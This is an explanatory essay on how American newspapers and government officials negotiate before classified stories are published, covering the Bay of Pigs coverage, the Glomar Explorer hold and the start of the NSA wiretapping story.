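# How newspapers and governments negotiate before classified stories are published

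## How newspapers and officials negotiate over a classified story

American newspapers usually tell the government before they publish one of its secrets. Most of these secrets are classified, meaning that the government has formally marked them secret and officials may not share them with people who lack clearance. In pre-publication consultation, a reporter describes the planned story to the agency concerned, officials raise their objections, and the editors consider those objections before deciding what to print. Britain has a standing system of advisory notices for this purpose. In the United States, consultation is customary but not required by law.

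Outsiders see little of these negotiations, because editors and officials hold most of them off the record and a story that an editor agrees not to run leaves no trace in the paper. The public learns about them mainly from journalists who discuss them afterwards, and from a smaller number of officials who give the other side. One of the fullest accounts is Allan Siegal's *Secrets about Secrets* (2007). Siegal, who had retired after 45 years at the New York Times, interviewed reporters and editors at major newspapers and networks in late 2006, after politicians had accused some of them of treason that year. He found that they consulted officials constantly.

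### The usual steps

Newspapers rarely get a whole classified story from one person. Leonard Downie, then executive editor of the Washington Post, told Rachel Smolkin for *Judgment Calls* (2006) that he could recall no such case since 1971, when Daniel Ellsberg gave the New York Times the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Usually a reporter who covers an agency collects fragments from people who each know part of the matter, and asks so many questions that officials can tell a story is being prepared.

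Reporters formally approach the government once they are sure of their facts. Dana Priest, who covered intelligence for the Post, told Siegal that she waited until she was confident of her reporting and ready to write, then called the CIA's public affairs office, described what she had, and waited for an answer. Christopher Isham, who ran investigations at ABC News, worked similarly. The agency would tell him either that the story was the dumbest thing it had ever heard or that it would cause serious problems, in which case he asked what they were.

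Officials respond in different ways. Barton Gellman, another Post reporter, said that his most frequent contact sometimes corrected a fact, sometimes blustered and sometimes declined to engage. At times the contact asked the Post to leave out something he admitted was true. Officials most commonly make such requests to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques that an agency uses to gather intelligence. Occasionally an official told Gellman another secret to explain why he should not print the one he already knew.

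Newspapers have a harder time when officials refuse to talk. Jeffrey Smith, a former CIA general counsel who later represented journalists, recalled a newspaper that wanted guidance from an agency to avoid putting lives at risk. The agency refused to talk to the paper at all, because talking would confirm the secret. Seymour Hersh of the New Yorker had checked his most sensitive reporting with senior officials for years, but under President George W. Bush they stopped returning his calls. He began vetting stories with staff officers outside the chain of command, and drove around leaving material in people's mailboxes.

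If the agency seriously objects, its request moves up to more senior people. Steve Coll, a former managing editor of the Post, said that editors there told the reporter to find out whether the worried official spoke for his boss and, if so, whether the boss would come to the phone. Bill Keller, executive editor of the Times from 2003, described a "tacit protocol" in which someone fairly senior in the administration calls someone fairly senior at the paper. His predecessor Joseph Lelyveld was stricter. *Anatomy of a Secret* (Greenway, 2012) reports that he would consider holding a story only if the director of the CIA or of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, made the request. He thought this would weed out trivial complaints from bureaucrats. Very rarely, the president calls the publisher.

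More senior officials do not always demand less. In December 2002 Gellman had learned of a technique that al-Qaeda was using to elude American pursuers. He spoke at length with the head of one of the intelligence agencies, and they agreed on wording he could print. Then Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for a conference call with Gellman and Downie, said she could not accept the compromise, and gave some of her reasons. The Post dropped the point.

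Keller, Downie and Dean Baquet, then editor of the Los Angeles Times, all pushed to have the reporter attend such meetings, because the reporter knows the story best. Officials often dislike this. They worry that a reporter who hears the correct version of a half-right fact will fix it in the story, even if the briefing was off the record. Keller answered that if a briefing persuaded him that part of a story was wrong, he would cut that part, but would not put in the correct version without going back to the administration.

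After that the editor decides. Ben Bradlee, who edited the Post during Watergate, told Greenway that his first criterion was "you make the decision, not they." He added that editors owe officials a real hearing. Keller said he asked himself how far he trusted the sources and the officials who wanted him to stop, how secret the information really was, and whether the paper could tell the story in a way that lowered the risk.

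### Four outcomes

An editor can hear the government's objections and still publish. In January 2002 the Los Angeles Times had a story that the CIA was recruiting Iranian-American businessmen as informants on their trips to Iran. Dean Baquet, then the managing editor, waited a day so that George Tenet, the CIA director, could make his case. Tenet argued on principle that newspapers should not write about ongoing operations. Baquet found this vague and believed that people in the community already knew about the recruiting. He consulted other editors and published. Jack Nelson's *U.S. Government Secrecy and the Current Crackdown on Leaks* (2002) also reports the view of Bill Harlow, the CIA's spokesman, who said that the plan had worked quite well until the story appeared and got far more attention in Iran than in America, though outsiders can't check this without access to the CIA's files.

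Much more often, the editor publishes the story but leaves out a fact, such as a name or a country. James Woolsey, who directed the CIA from 1993 to 1995, twice went to senior news executives about a single fact that would have put a source or a method at risk. Both times they told him the story did not depend on that fact and published without it. Harlow thought that changing a few words was often enough. He also described a case from the mid-1990s in which the Times agreed to delete a CIA informant's name but still described the man in some detail. The man disappeared soon afterwards, and his family believed that terrorists had killed him. In Harlow's account, the omission failed because the remaining details were enough to identify him.

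A hold delays a story without settling whether it will be published. It may last only hours. In late 2001 CBS News knew of the first American ground raid in Afghanistan while it was happening, and waited to report it until the soldiers had left Afghan airspace. Other holds last much longer, as the New York Times's hold on its warrantless-wiretapping story did. James Risen, one of the reporters on that story, had agreed to an earlier hold, which he describes in The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018). About a year before the attacks of September 2001, he learned that CIA officers had gone to Afghanistan to ask Ahmed Shah Massoud, a rebel leader, for help against Osama bin Laden. George Tenet, the CIA director, telephoned and said that disclosure would endanger the officers. Risen agreed to wait, and wrote the story only after the attacks. Later investigations judged the CIA's pursuit of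 bin Laden before 2001 half-hearted. Risen came to wonder whether an earlier story might have forced the agency to pursue him more seriously, and this made him much less willing to agree to another hold.

Lastly, the editor can decide not to publish the story at all. Downie told Siegal that in 16 years as editor he had never suppressed an entire story because of a government appeal. But CBS dropped a report on American methods against roadside bombs in Iraq after the Pentagon objected, and its correspondent David Martin later thought that the network could have run it without much harm. During the Vietnam War the Chicago Sun-Times learned that the Pentagon had considered using a nuclear bomb on Haiphong harbour. Officials said that they had contingency plans for nearly everything and that nobody was proposing this one. The paper's editor, James Hoge, decided that the story would mislead people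 and never ran it.

Reporters sometimes withhold a story without asking anybody. During the 1991 Gulf War, Gellman learned how American pilots were locating buried Iraqi tanks. Armour sheds heat at a different rate from desert sand, so soon after sundown a tank showed up on infrared sensors as a cold spot. Publishing this could have let Iraq take countermeasures, and the Post never seriously considered it.

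### The "shadow government" bunkers, 2002

In early 2002 Gellman and his colleague Susan Schmidt learned that Bush had sent senior officials to live in underground bunkers far from Washington, so that a government would survive if terrorists destroyed the capital. The plans dated from the Cold War, but Bush was the first president to activate them. All of this was top secret. Gellman describes the talks that followed in *Making Decisions About What to Publish*, taken from his 2003 lectures at Princeton University.

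The White House made contact first, because it had heard that Gellman was asking questions. Andrew Card, the chief of staff, called Downie and said he could not believe the Post would publish such a thing. He asked for a chance to be heard if the paper seriously intended to. Gellman called Card's office the next day to offer him that chance, and Card's deputy, Joe Hagin, invited Gellman over.

Gellman asked what the government wanted to protect, and Hagin said everything. Gellman replied that this would not work, and had the impression that Hagin had not expected it to. Hagin narrowed his demand as they talked. He cared most about keeping the Post from disclosing the sites of the bunkers, the names of the people in them, and how they got there. Gellman said that he saw good reasons for concern and would probably agree, but that he was not yet convinced. He argued that readers would not believe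 so large a claim without details. He also asked what the White House thought bin Laden could do to bunkers that could withstand a hydrogen bomb.

Downie had already told Gellman that the Post would definitely not publish those details. Gellman kept this from the White House because its uncertainty had got him into the building. He then pointed out that he had not come only to take things out of the story, and asked what Hagin could add. He came away with some new facts, including the number of people deployed. Once Hagin was sure that the story would run, he gave a quotation on the record, which served the White House's purpose and also made the story much more credible. This is Gellman's version, and it doesn't quite fit the picture of journalists who simply listen to the government's concerns, because both men were bargaining.

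The Post ran the story on 1 March 2002. It reported that officials rotated through one of two fortified sites on the East Coast, and that the paper had agreed to a White House request not to identify the two principal locations. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported the same day that the officials lived underground around the clock, apart from their families, most commonly for 90 days. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, said that nobody had notified him of the arrangement. Leaving out the locations evidently did not weaken the part of the story about how the country was governed.

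It is less clear whether this protected anything. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, noted in a newsletter item, *"Shadow Government" Story Illuminates Media Politics* (2002), that only a few such bunkers lie within a helicopter ride of Washington and that many publications, including the Post, had already described them. Two other publications had reported the deployment itself the previous October without attracting much notice. The New York Post then printed a photograph of the front of one of the sites.

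Gellman went through a similar negotiation that December. The Energy Department's laboratories had hurriedly deployed a ring of sensors to detect nuclear material entering Washington, but the ring did not work. Officials preferred that he not mention it, but they were more concerned that he would describe why it failed, since that would tell an attacker how to defeat it. They settled for very general wording.

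### Why the two sides talk

Officials negotiate partly because American courts will almost never block publication for them. When the Times began to print the Pentagon Papers in June 1971, the government sued to stop it. On 30 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The short unsigned opinion, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Classified Documents* explains, repeated that any prior restraint, meaning a government act that forbids publication in advance, carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and found that the government had not overcome it. Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, pointed out that the government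 could still prosecute a publisher afterwards. It has rarely done so. Up to 2002, according to Nelson, only one person had ever been convicted under the Espionage Act of 1917 for leaking secrets to the press, a naval analyst who supplied photographs. In 2024, however, Julian Assange, the founder of the leak-publishing site WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty under the same act to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information.

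Officials' main tool is persuasion, and for a long time they took care not to weaken it. Risen writes that before about 2001 the government opened leak investigations and then let them lapse. He thinks one reason was that officials regularly negotiated with the press to keep sensitive stories unpublished, and understood that a tougher line might end that arrangement.

Editors have their own reasons to listen to officials. They do not want to get anyone killed, they can learn things from the talks, as Gellman did, and they know they will be blamed if they refuse to listen and something goes wrong. Martin of CBS had two early lessons in the risks of publishing. In October 1983 he reported that an American naval force was heading for Grenada, after checking the story with Pentagon officials, who did not warn him off. He later heard that the report had prompted Fidel Castro to send troops. The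 same month he reported that intercepted communications linked Iran to the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, and he said the Iranians then switched to couriers. But Thomas Powers, a historian of intelligence, told Smolkin that you could search the literature without finding three cases of publication harming national security. Martin's two stories may be such cases, though he was relying on what others had told him about their effects.

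Gellman thought neither governments nor journalists could be trusted to decide alone what should stay secret. In *Secrecy, Security and Self-Government*, a 2003 Century Foundation lecture, he said that whether secrets are kept depends on competition between governments that hide them and journalists who look for them. He thought this competition worked fairly well.

### The rules that editors state

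The Washington Post put its policy on record earlier and more fully than most papers. Katharine Graham, its former publisher, explained it in a November 1988 speech to CIA executives, *Secrecy and the Press*, which Siegal quotes. She said the Post always asked the responsible officials for their views before publishing. The publisher was told about any story with national security implications and took part in the decision. The paper did not rush to print everything it found, she said, and when it had substantial doubt about a story's effect, it tended to delay the story or not publish it at all.

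Keller and Baquet wrote the best-known statement in July 2006, after both their papers had disclosed a secret programme to monitor international bank transfers and the president had called the disclosure disgraceful. In their joint article, *When do we publish a secret?*, they promised not to run a story on a classified programme until the responsible officials had had a fair chance to comment. If officials argued that publication was dangerous, the editors would put the story on hold and give them a respectful hearing, often off the record. They would then weigh the merits of publishing against the risks, though they admitted they had no formula for doing so. They gave examples of their own restraint, such as holding Times articles that might have jeopardised efforts to protect vulnerable stockpiles of nuclear material. They insisted that they could not surrender the decision to the government.

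Officials disagreed with editors about who should weigh the public's interest in a story against the risk to national security. Robert Deitz, senior councillor to the CIA director, said in December 2006 that he had thought national elections chose the person who does that balancing, and that he could not see what training equipped newspaper editors for it. He was also scornful of editors who offered never to print troop movements. He said al-Qaeda had no use for the position of an American flotilla, and that the real damage came from newspapers explaining how the NSA had tapped a system.

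Doyle McManus, Washington bureau chief of the Los Angeles Times, was more specific than Keller and Baquet about what his paper left out. One category was information that puts Americans or their allies at imminent risk. If the public still had a compelling interest in the story, the paper asked how much time officials needed to get people to safety. The other was colourful detail about spying, such as code words, the names of operations, the address of a safe house, or the restaurant where agents meet. These details make a story livelier but are seldom essential, so they are easy to cut. However, he said intelligence people push to cut every detail.

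Gellman instead listed what the Post would seldom or never protect. The paper almost never agreed to withhold a fact that exposed a government lie, even a well-meant one, and it gave no special weight to diplomatic embarrassment. Isham at ABC likewise thought a claim of diplomatic problems "a little soft."

Editors do not always keep to this under pressure. Baquet gave an example in Jack Goldsmith's *Interview With Dean Baquet, Executive Editor of New York Times* (2015). When an American drone killed the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in 2011, Baquet was managing editor of the Times and on deadline. The acting CIA director called and said that if the paper mentioned the drone's base in Saudi Arabia, the Saudis would close it. Baquet changed the line to a vague reference to the Arabian Peninsula. By his account, every other outlet named the country the next day, and he concluded that the reason had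 been geopolitical and that he had agreed too automatically. Since then, he had told the agencies to give him a compelling, specific reason. The paper's Washington bureau chief told HuffPost that requests to withhold had become almost routine, which did not help the agencies' case.

### The Aspen meetings and why they stalled

After the September 2001 attacks some journalists and officials, worried about a new law against leaks, tried to agree on rules that both sides would accept. In 2000 Congress had passed a bill that would have made it a felony for officials to disclose any classified information, and President Bill Clinton vetoed it only after a late campaign by news executives. Soon after the attacks Scott Armstrong, an investigative journalist, and Smith, the former CIA lawyer, began to bring bureau chiefs and intelligence officials together in Washington for off-the-record dinners,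 which they called the Dialogue. Members of the administration's task force on leaks came to some of the sessions, and in October 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, told Congress that he would not seek a new law for the time being.

In June 2003 many of the same people met at Queenstown, Maryland, under the Aspen Institute, a policy forum. Adam Clymer's *Journalism, Security and the Public Interest* (2003) records the five practices on which the participants, most of them news executives, agreed:

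1. Journalists have a duty to inform the public, and a responsibility to consider the consequences, including direct damage to the nation's security or to public safety.
2. When officials object to a story or want it put off, journalists should take the government's view into account.
3. They should give serious consideration to the risk of compromising investigations and sensitive operations that are still going on.
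4. Before a story runs, a responsible editor or executive should know how credible, knowledgeable and self-interested the crucial confidential sources are, and be prepared to find out who they are.
5. Journalists should tell their audience about any agreement with the government, in the story itself.

The first three require an editor to think but leave the decision open. Clymer explains that the wording was spare because every added detail started a new argument. There was more agreement on specific cases. If an official could pinpoint the danger, for instance by showing that a fact came from a conversation overheard on a particular day, the editor could cut that fact without the public losing anything. A brief delay to get an agent out also seemed reasonable. The fifth practice requires something a reader can check, and the Post had already done it with the bunkers. But Dean Singleton,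 who ran the MediaNews newspaper chain, said it was very dangerous for the press ever to make deals with the government.

At a second meeting, in Aspen, Colorado, in July 2005, participants tried to rank secrets in "concentric circles" of sensitivity. The innermost circle held information whose disclosure was likely to cause the imminent and demonstrable loss of a human life or of an American intelligence source. Several publications stressed that even a danger to American lives did not automatically rule out publication. The outer circle covered secret systems for collecting intelligence, imminent war plans, military weaknesses, diplomatic secrets and police operations such as a pending search warrant. The group also wanted each intelligence agency to name press officers with the authority to say something useful.

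Participants were to take up the circles at a higher-level gathering later that year, which never took place. Judith Miller, a Times reporter, had gone to jail that July for refusing to name a source, and in December the Times published its wiretapping story. When the Dialogue resumed in October 2006, at Wye River in Maryland, the intelligence officials were furious about both the wiretapping story and the bank-monitoring story. Thomas Curley, head of the Associated Press, told his board that the general counsel to the director of national intelligence had spoken of a widespread belief in government that the media were trying to expose every programme in the war on terror. General Michael Hayden, the CIA director, mentioned a new secrecy law in a dinner speech. Some guests took this as a threat, though one of them said Hayden denied it when asked directly. The organisers had circulated the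 circles as background reading but could not get participants to discuss them. Participants adopted no recommendations and could not agree to release a summary of the previous meeting.

Smith thought the government should next give examples of leaks that had done damage, since it always claimed harm but never said what the harm was. Hayden addressed the question in a radio interview that November, saying that disclosures had led to deaths but that he could not connect a particular story to a particular result in an open setting.

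## The Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 and the sunken submarine in 1975

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in south-west Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. Before the invasion, the New York Times toned down its main story about the plan but printed most of what it knew, and there is no good evidence that President John F. Kennedy asked it for anything. American journalists have nevertheless long cited the invasion as a warning against holding back news, because the Times supposedly kept quiet at Kennedy's request.

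### What the Times changed

Tad Szulc, a foreign correspondent for the Times, filed the story from Miami on 6 April, reporting that CIA-trained rebels were about to invade Cuba. W. Joseph Campbell, who studies myths about the American press, described the editing in The Conversation's *60 years after Bay of Pigs, New York Times role and myth*.

The editors cut the statements that the invasion was imminent because they considered this a prediction. According to GBH's *The New York Times and the Bay of Pigs* (2016), whose author had studied the episode for a 1986 article in Journalism Quarterly, managing editor Turner Catledge also reasoned that Szulc was unsure of the timing and that, even if Szulc was right, the White House could postpone the landing once the story appeared.

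They also removed the reference to the CIA. Catledge later wrote that he hesitated to name the agency when the paper might not be able to document the charge. The replacement was "United States officials" according to Campbell and "United States experts" according to GBH. Either way, readers learned that Americans were involved but not which agency employed them.

Finally, Catledge cut the headline from four columns to one. Harrison Salisbury, a former Times editor who wrote an insider's history of the paper, said a four-column headline would have signalled "a story of exceptional importance." Catledge thought the story no longer justified four columns without a date. Several of his subordinates were furious.

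The article still ran at the top of the front page on 7 April, at about a thousand words, under the headline "Anti-Castro Units Trained To Fight At Florida Bases". Catledge maintained in his autobiography that any intelligent reader could see from it that the American government was training Cuban rebels for an invasion. Two days later the front page carried another article by Szulc, about the exile leaders' attempts to settle their rivalries while preparing "a thrust" against Castro. It said that a "liberation army" was in the last stages of training in Central America and Louisiana, and that its leaders were counting on an uprising inside Cuba. This second article, published eight days before the landing, gave a fairly accurate outline of the actual plan.

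Other papers, including the Miami Herald and the New York Herald Tribune, also covered the story, according to Media Myth Alert's *NY Times suppression myth makes appearance in Freedom of Speech* (2015), a post on Campbell's blog. James Reston, the Times's Washington bureau chief, wrote in a column at the time that "the papers have been full of reports of U.S. aid to overthrow Castro". Pierre Salinger, Kennedy's press secretary, later joked that anyone who knew only what was in the news that April knew an enormous amount.

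### Whether Kennedy intervened

The popular version of the Bay of Pigs episode takes several forms. In The Nation's telling, Kennedy telephoned the publisher of the Times, and the paper yielded to his demand for a smaller and vaguer story. Frontline's 2007 survey, *national security v. the role of the press*, says instead that the Times alerted the administration and Kennedy asked it to back away, which would make it an ordinary pre-publication consultation. Times journalists have also repeated the popular version, though it reflects badly on their paper. *A history of publishing, and not publishing, secrets*, a July 2006 Times article reposted by Newswatch, says the paper removed the references to the CIA at the government's request, and the Times's 2016 obituary of Castro said much the same.

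Campbell found nothing to support this. According to the Kennedy Library, White House logs show no calls to Catledge or other senior Times executives on 6 April, the day the editors worked on the article. Kennedy spent the late afternoon on the presidential yacht with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and got back at nearly 6:30 p.m., shortly before the first edition went to press. Salisbury was adamant that the government did not know the Times was about to publish Szulc's story, though it knew that reporters were asking questions in Miami. The 1986 study also concluded that nobody had contacted the White House beforehand.

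A call from Kennedy is therefore very unlikely. It is much less clear from this evidence why the editors made the cuts. Both the publisher, Orville Dryfoos, and Reston were wary of interfering in national security, and Catledge recalled that Reston would have preferred not to run the story at all. As early as 1975, The Harvard Crimson's *It's All in the Family* held that the publisher had the article toned down at Reston's urging, because Reston feared that reporting an imminent invasion would harm it. Catledge gave his reasons in an autobiography written years later, when the episode had become notorious and he had a clear motive to describe the cuts as a matter of accuracy. The cuts fit either explanation, because the date was unverified and was also the first detail that an editor worried about the men on the boats would have removed.

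*Puncturing the Times-suppression myth* (Campbell, 2010) argues that the legend that the Times suppressed its Bay of Pigs reporting comes from confusion with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During that crisis, Kennedy asked the Times to postpone a report that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the paper complied.

### Kennedy's remark and its uses

About a week before the landing, Kennedy complained to Salinger that Castro didn't need agents in America because he could read it all in the newspapers. Soon afterwards he gave a speech asking journalists to consider whether a story was in the interest of national security as well as whether it was news. Some months after the invasion, however, he told Catledge that fuller coverage in the Times would have saved his administration from "a colossal mistake". In Campbell's account, he said something similar to Times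 executives in 1962.

Kennedy's two complaints can't both be right. If the newspapers had already told Castro everything, it is hard to see how a little more detail would have made Kennedy call off the invasion. He already knew the date and the CIA's role, so publishing them could have stopped him only by provoking a public outcry. Szulc's article appeared ten days before the invasion, which left time for one. Reston thought it ridiculous that more detail would have stopped the invasion, and said that the operation "had been cranked up too far" to stop. Campbell sees Kennedy's remark as a way of shifting blame from the people who ordered the invasion to a newspaper that had reported it. GBH suggests that Kennedy may have wanted to flatter Catledge and Dryfoos.

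Editors have nevertheless found the remark useful because in it a president concedes that a newspaper should have published more. Bill Keller wrote in 2006 that the Times's biggest failures had generally come from reporting too little, and gave the Bay of Pigs as his example. In 2007, The Nation's *News Not Fit to Print?* quoted Keller to criticize his own paper for agreeing not to mention a trip by Vice President Dick Cheney until he had left Pakistan. Journalists were still citing the precedent in 2026, in arguments over an American raid on Venezuela.

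### The Glomar Explorer

Fourteen years after the Bay of Pigs, the government did ask the press to keep a secret, and about a dozen news organisations agreed. In March 1968 a Soviet submarine, the K-129, sank in the North Pacific with its crew and three nuclear missiles. The Soviet navy searched in the wrong place and gave up, but American intelligence found the wreck more than three miles down. According to M. Todd Bennett's *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (2024), the submarine was out of date, but the CIA wanted it because a working cipher machine and information on how it worked might help American codebreakers read Soviet naval messages, which they had never managed to do.

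The CIA called the recovery project AZORIAN, though the press knew it as Project Jennifer. The agency needed a ship that could lower a giant claw to the sea floor, and a cover story for building it. The famously secretive industrialist Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, which was supposedly built to mine manganese from the ocean floor. In the summer of 1974 the claw gripped the submarine and began to lift it, but partway up some of the tines failed and most of the wreck fell back. The crew recovered the forward section, without the missiles or the code room. The CIA had by then spent about $350 million, and it began to plan a second attempt.

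The secret got out because of a burglary in June 1974, just before the ship sailed. Thieves broke into the Los Angeles offices of Hughes's company Summa and stole papers, one of which linked Hughes and the CIA to the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency asked the FBI for help, the FBI turned to the Los Angeles police, and the search started rumours that reached reporters.

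### Colby's calls

William Colby, the CIA director, had already been dealing with individual journalists for a year. Seymour Hersh of the New York Times heard a few details of the project in late 1973 and stopped working on the story after Colby made a request to the paper early in 1974. In September Lloyd Shearer of Parade magazine heard about the project from one of the ship's crew and tried to confirm it with Summa, which alerted the CIA. According to Time's *The Press*, published in March 1975, Colby reached Shearer some months later, confirmed the basic facts, and persuaded him to keep quiet by explaining that the wreck might yield top-secret coding equipment.

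The Los Angeles Times then printed a first report, on 7 February 1975 according to the CIA and 8 February according to Time. The story, on the front page of the early edition, was garbled and placed the submarine in the Atlantic. A CIA official quickly telephoned the editor, William Thomas. He could not get the story withdrawn, but he persuaded Thomas to move it to page 18 in later editions. Colby then briefed Thomas, who came to think that further publication would have done some harm.

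Colby and his colleagues went on guarding the secret after a large newspaper had printed it because they had a precedent in mind, as the D.C. Circuit (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, later recounted. In 1942 the Chicago Tribune had published a story revealing that the United States had broken the Japanese naval code, and Japan had failed to act on it. Time's *Espionage*, a companion article, reports that the CIA waited anxiously after the Los Angeles story to see whether Moscow would react, and insisted that it had not. Colby therefore told editors that the Glomar Explorer would go back for the rest of the submarine in good summer weather, and that publicity would stop it.

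Colby or his deputies made this case to the Washington Post, the Washington Star, Newsweek, Time, ABC, NBC and CBS, and all of them agreed to wait. Time did so after a telephone call in which Colby described the project as legitimate and a matter of national security. Katharine Graham, publisher of the Post, found his argument "rational".

Editors attached conditions to holding the submarine story. Hersh (1975), in *C.I.A. Ship Brought Up Part of Soviet Sub Lost in 1968*, describes the conditions set by the New York Times, which had resumed its own reporting after the Los Angeles story. The paper would wait until the CIA either tried again or abandoned the project, but it told the agency that it would publish a full account if it learned that others were about to disclose the details. The D.C. Circuit's *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981) describes the arrangement more generally, saying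 that news organisations agreed to hold the story, at least until someone else published it, in exchange for briefings. The briefings gave them accurate information about a secret project, and they lost little by waiting as long as their rivals waited too.

The public knows about these bargains partly because Harriet Ann Phillippi of Rolling Stone filed a Freedom of Information Act request in 1975 for the CIA's records of its dealings with the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, an answer Americans still call a "Glomar response". She sued, and Bennett reports that in 1977 the agency released 16 documents in full and 134 in part. According to Frontline's summary of the released papers, Colby and other officials got Parade, National Public Radio, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times to promise to hold the story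 for several weeks. In 1981 the court allowed the CIA to keep the rest secret, so the declassified account of the calls has gaps.

The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported at the end of March 1975 that when Colby visited a news organisation, he would boast about the others he had "locked up". He was telling each editor that no rival would publish the story first, which probably mattered as much to an editor worried about being scooped as the argument about national security.

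### How the hold ended

By the evening of 18 March 1975, the story was circulating widely among journalists and officials in Washington, though the CIA was still asking people to keep it secret. Jack Anderson, a syndicated columnist, then outlined it on his national radio broadcast. He said that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union was about to reveal it anyway. Experienced naval sources had also scoffed when he asked them what the submarine was worth. Anderson acknowledged having withheld other stories for the CIA.

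The other organisations followed within hours. The New York Times had Hersh's article ready and gave it a full page. The Los Angeles Times at first thought Anderson's broadcast did not release it from its promise, but changed its mind when it learned that the New York Times would publish. The Washington Post also had the story on its front page the next morning. The Christian Science Monitor quoted an outraged CIA man, who asked whether newspapers would now publish anything they could get their hands on.

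A. M. Rosenthal, managing editor of the New York Times, defended the wait by saying that the advantages of immediate publication had not outweighed the risk of disclosing an ongoing operation. After Anderson's broadcast, he considered the question academic. Tom Wicker, a columnist at the same paper, asked whether publication damages national security any less because somebody else has published first. Repeating identical information surely does less damage, but Anderson had given only an outline, while Hersh's article described the ship, the burial of the Soviet sailors, the technical failure and the planned return. The condition that Rosenthal and the other editors had set depended on whether the project was public, not on how much more their own articles would add.

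### Whether Colby was hiding an embarrassment

Several reporters suspected, with some reason, that the CIA wanted silence to avoid embarrassment. The agency had spent a very large sum on an obsolete submarine and missed the parts it most wanted. Its partner was Hughes, whose dealings with former president Richard Nixon were then coming to light, and Congress was starting to investigate the CIA over domestic spying. Hersh also found that the official argument had shifted. High-ranking intelligence officials told him they assumed the Soviets had picked up the Los Angeles story, the opposite of what the CIA told Time, and they now objected that more publicity would be "rubbing the Russians' noses in it".

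Declassified documents mostly support Colby. By Bennett's timeline, President Gerald Ford had approved the second recovery attempt on 6 February 1975, one day before the Los Angeles Times report, so the operation that Colby asked editors to protect was real. Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, describes a White House meeting on 19 March, the morning after Anderson's broadcast. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted to confirm the story because he thought the recovery "a marvel". Colby argued for silence, recalling that a summit meeting had collapsed in 1960 after President Dwight Eisenhower publicly accepted responsibility for a U-2 spy plane that the Soviets had shot down. He did not want to put Moscow under similar pressure. The debate suggests that officials were not hiding the project out of shame.

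Some journalists suspected that the CIA wanted the story out. Shearer wrote that the agency could point to a superb piece of spying at a time of scandal, and editors at the Post agreed that the affair had done it some political good. But the theory does not explain why Colby spent weeks telephoning editors to stop the story.

Publication did cause harm. By late June 1975 a Soviet ship was guarding the site, and the White House cancelled the second attempt. This is one case to set against Thomas Powers's claim that nobody could find three cases of harm from publication, although nobody can say how much of the blame belongs to Anderson and how much to the February report. Nor can outsiders judge what the second attempt might have recovered. Waiting also caused harm, though The Harvard Crimson overstated it when it complained that secrecy had left the public unable to object to $350 million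 of spending. The CIA had spent most of that money before any newspaper had a story to withhold. The public could still have objected to the second attempt, but the editors had agreed not to reveal it.

### Why a collective hold breaks

In a collective hold, several news organisations keep the same secret, each on condition that the others do, so any one of them can end it by publishing. Suppose, for illustration, that each of eleven organisations has a 5 per cent chance of publishing in any month and decides independently. The chance that all of them stay silent is about 57 per cent for one month (0.95^11) and about 32 per cent for two months, compared with about 90 per cent for a single organisation over two months. The two stages of the Glomar affair fit this pattern. Colby's arrangement with the New York Times alone lasted about a year, and the wider hold lasted less than six weeks.

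Anderson had the story, had promised nothing, and refused Colby's appeal, so the other journalists' promises could not keep it secret. An official in Colby's position therefore has to find every journalist who knows, but each approach can give the journalist new information. Colby's briefings confirmed the project to Shearer, who had only a crewman's word for it, and corrected Thomas, whose paper had the wrong ocean. By March, far more journalists could write an accurate account than in January.

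The delay also ended abruptly, because each editor had promised to wait only while the others did, and one broadcast freed nearly all of them to publish at once. They had had weeks to prepare, and had spent some of that time watching one another for signs that someone was about to publish. Anderson seems to have been the only one who sought a second opinion on the submarine's value. Benjamin Bradlee of the Post said on the morning of publication that only the CIA could tell him whether the story had done harm, and that he was not sure he would believe it. Hersh told the Crimson that he wished the Times had published "without the cover of Jack Anderson taking all the heat".

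Competition also undoes smaller agreements. In 1985 the New York Times reported that a Marine colonel in the White House was overseeing the secret war in Nicaragua, but left out his name because officials said that printing it might endanger his life. The Post identified him the next day as Oliver North. In 1986 the Post held a story about an American tap on a Soviet undersea cable for weeks at the government's request, then learned that Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, had already told the Russians about it. NBC broadcast the story before the Post published it.

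## The warrantless wiretapping story, held from 2004 to 2005

By late October 2004 two New York Times reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had drafted an article revealing that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping on people inside the United States without warrants. The Times held the story for almost fourteen months at the request of President George W. Bush's administration, then published it on its website on the evening of 15 December 2005. Greenway notes that no competing paper learned the secret in that time, so the editors never faced the kind of rivalry that ended the Glomar hold. The pressure to publish came from Risen, who had put the story in a book.

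### The programme and the law it bypassed

Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, CIA director George Tenet asked Michael Hayden, then head of the NSA, whether he could do anything more. Hayden said he could not under his existing authority, and Tenet replied that he had not asked that. The television documentary *United States of Secrets* (Kirk and Wiser, 2014) recounts that Hayden then took a plan to the White House and that President Bush secretly authorised it on 4 October 2001. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, wrote the order and kept it in his own safe. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, had to reapprove the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, every 45 days.

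The programme had two main parts. The NSA listened to the international phone calls and read the international e-mails of people in the United States whom it had linked to suspected terrorists, sometimes only through a chain of phone numbers. It also collected metadata, the records of who had called or e-mailed whom, on millions of Americans it did not suspect of anything.

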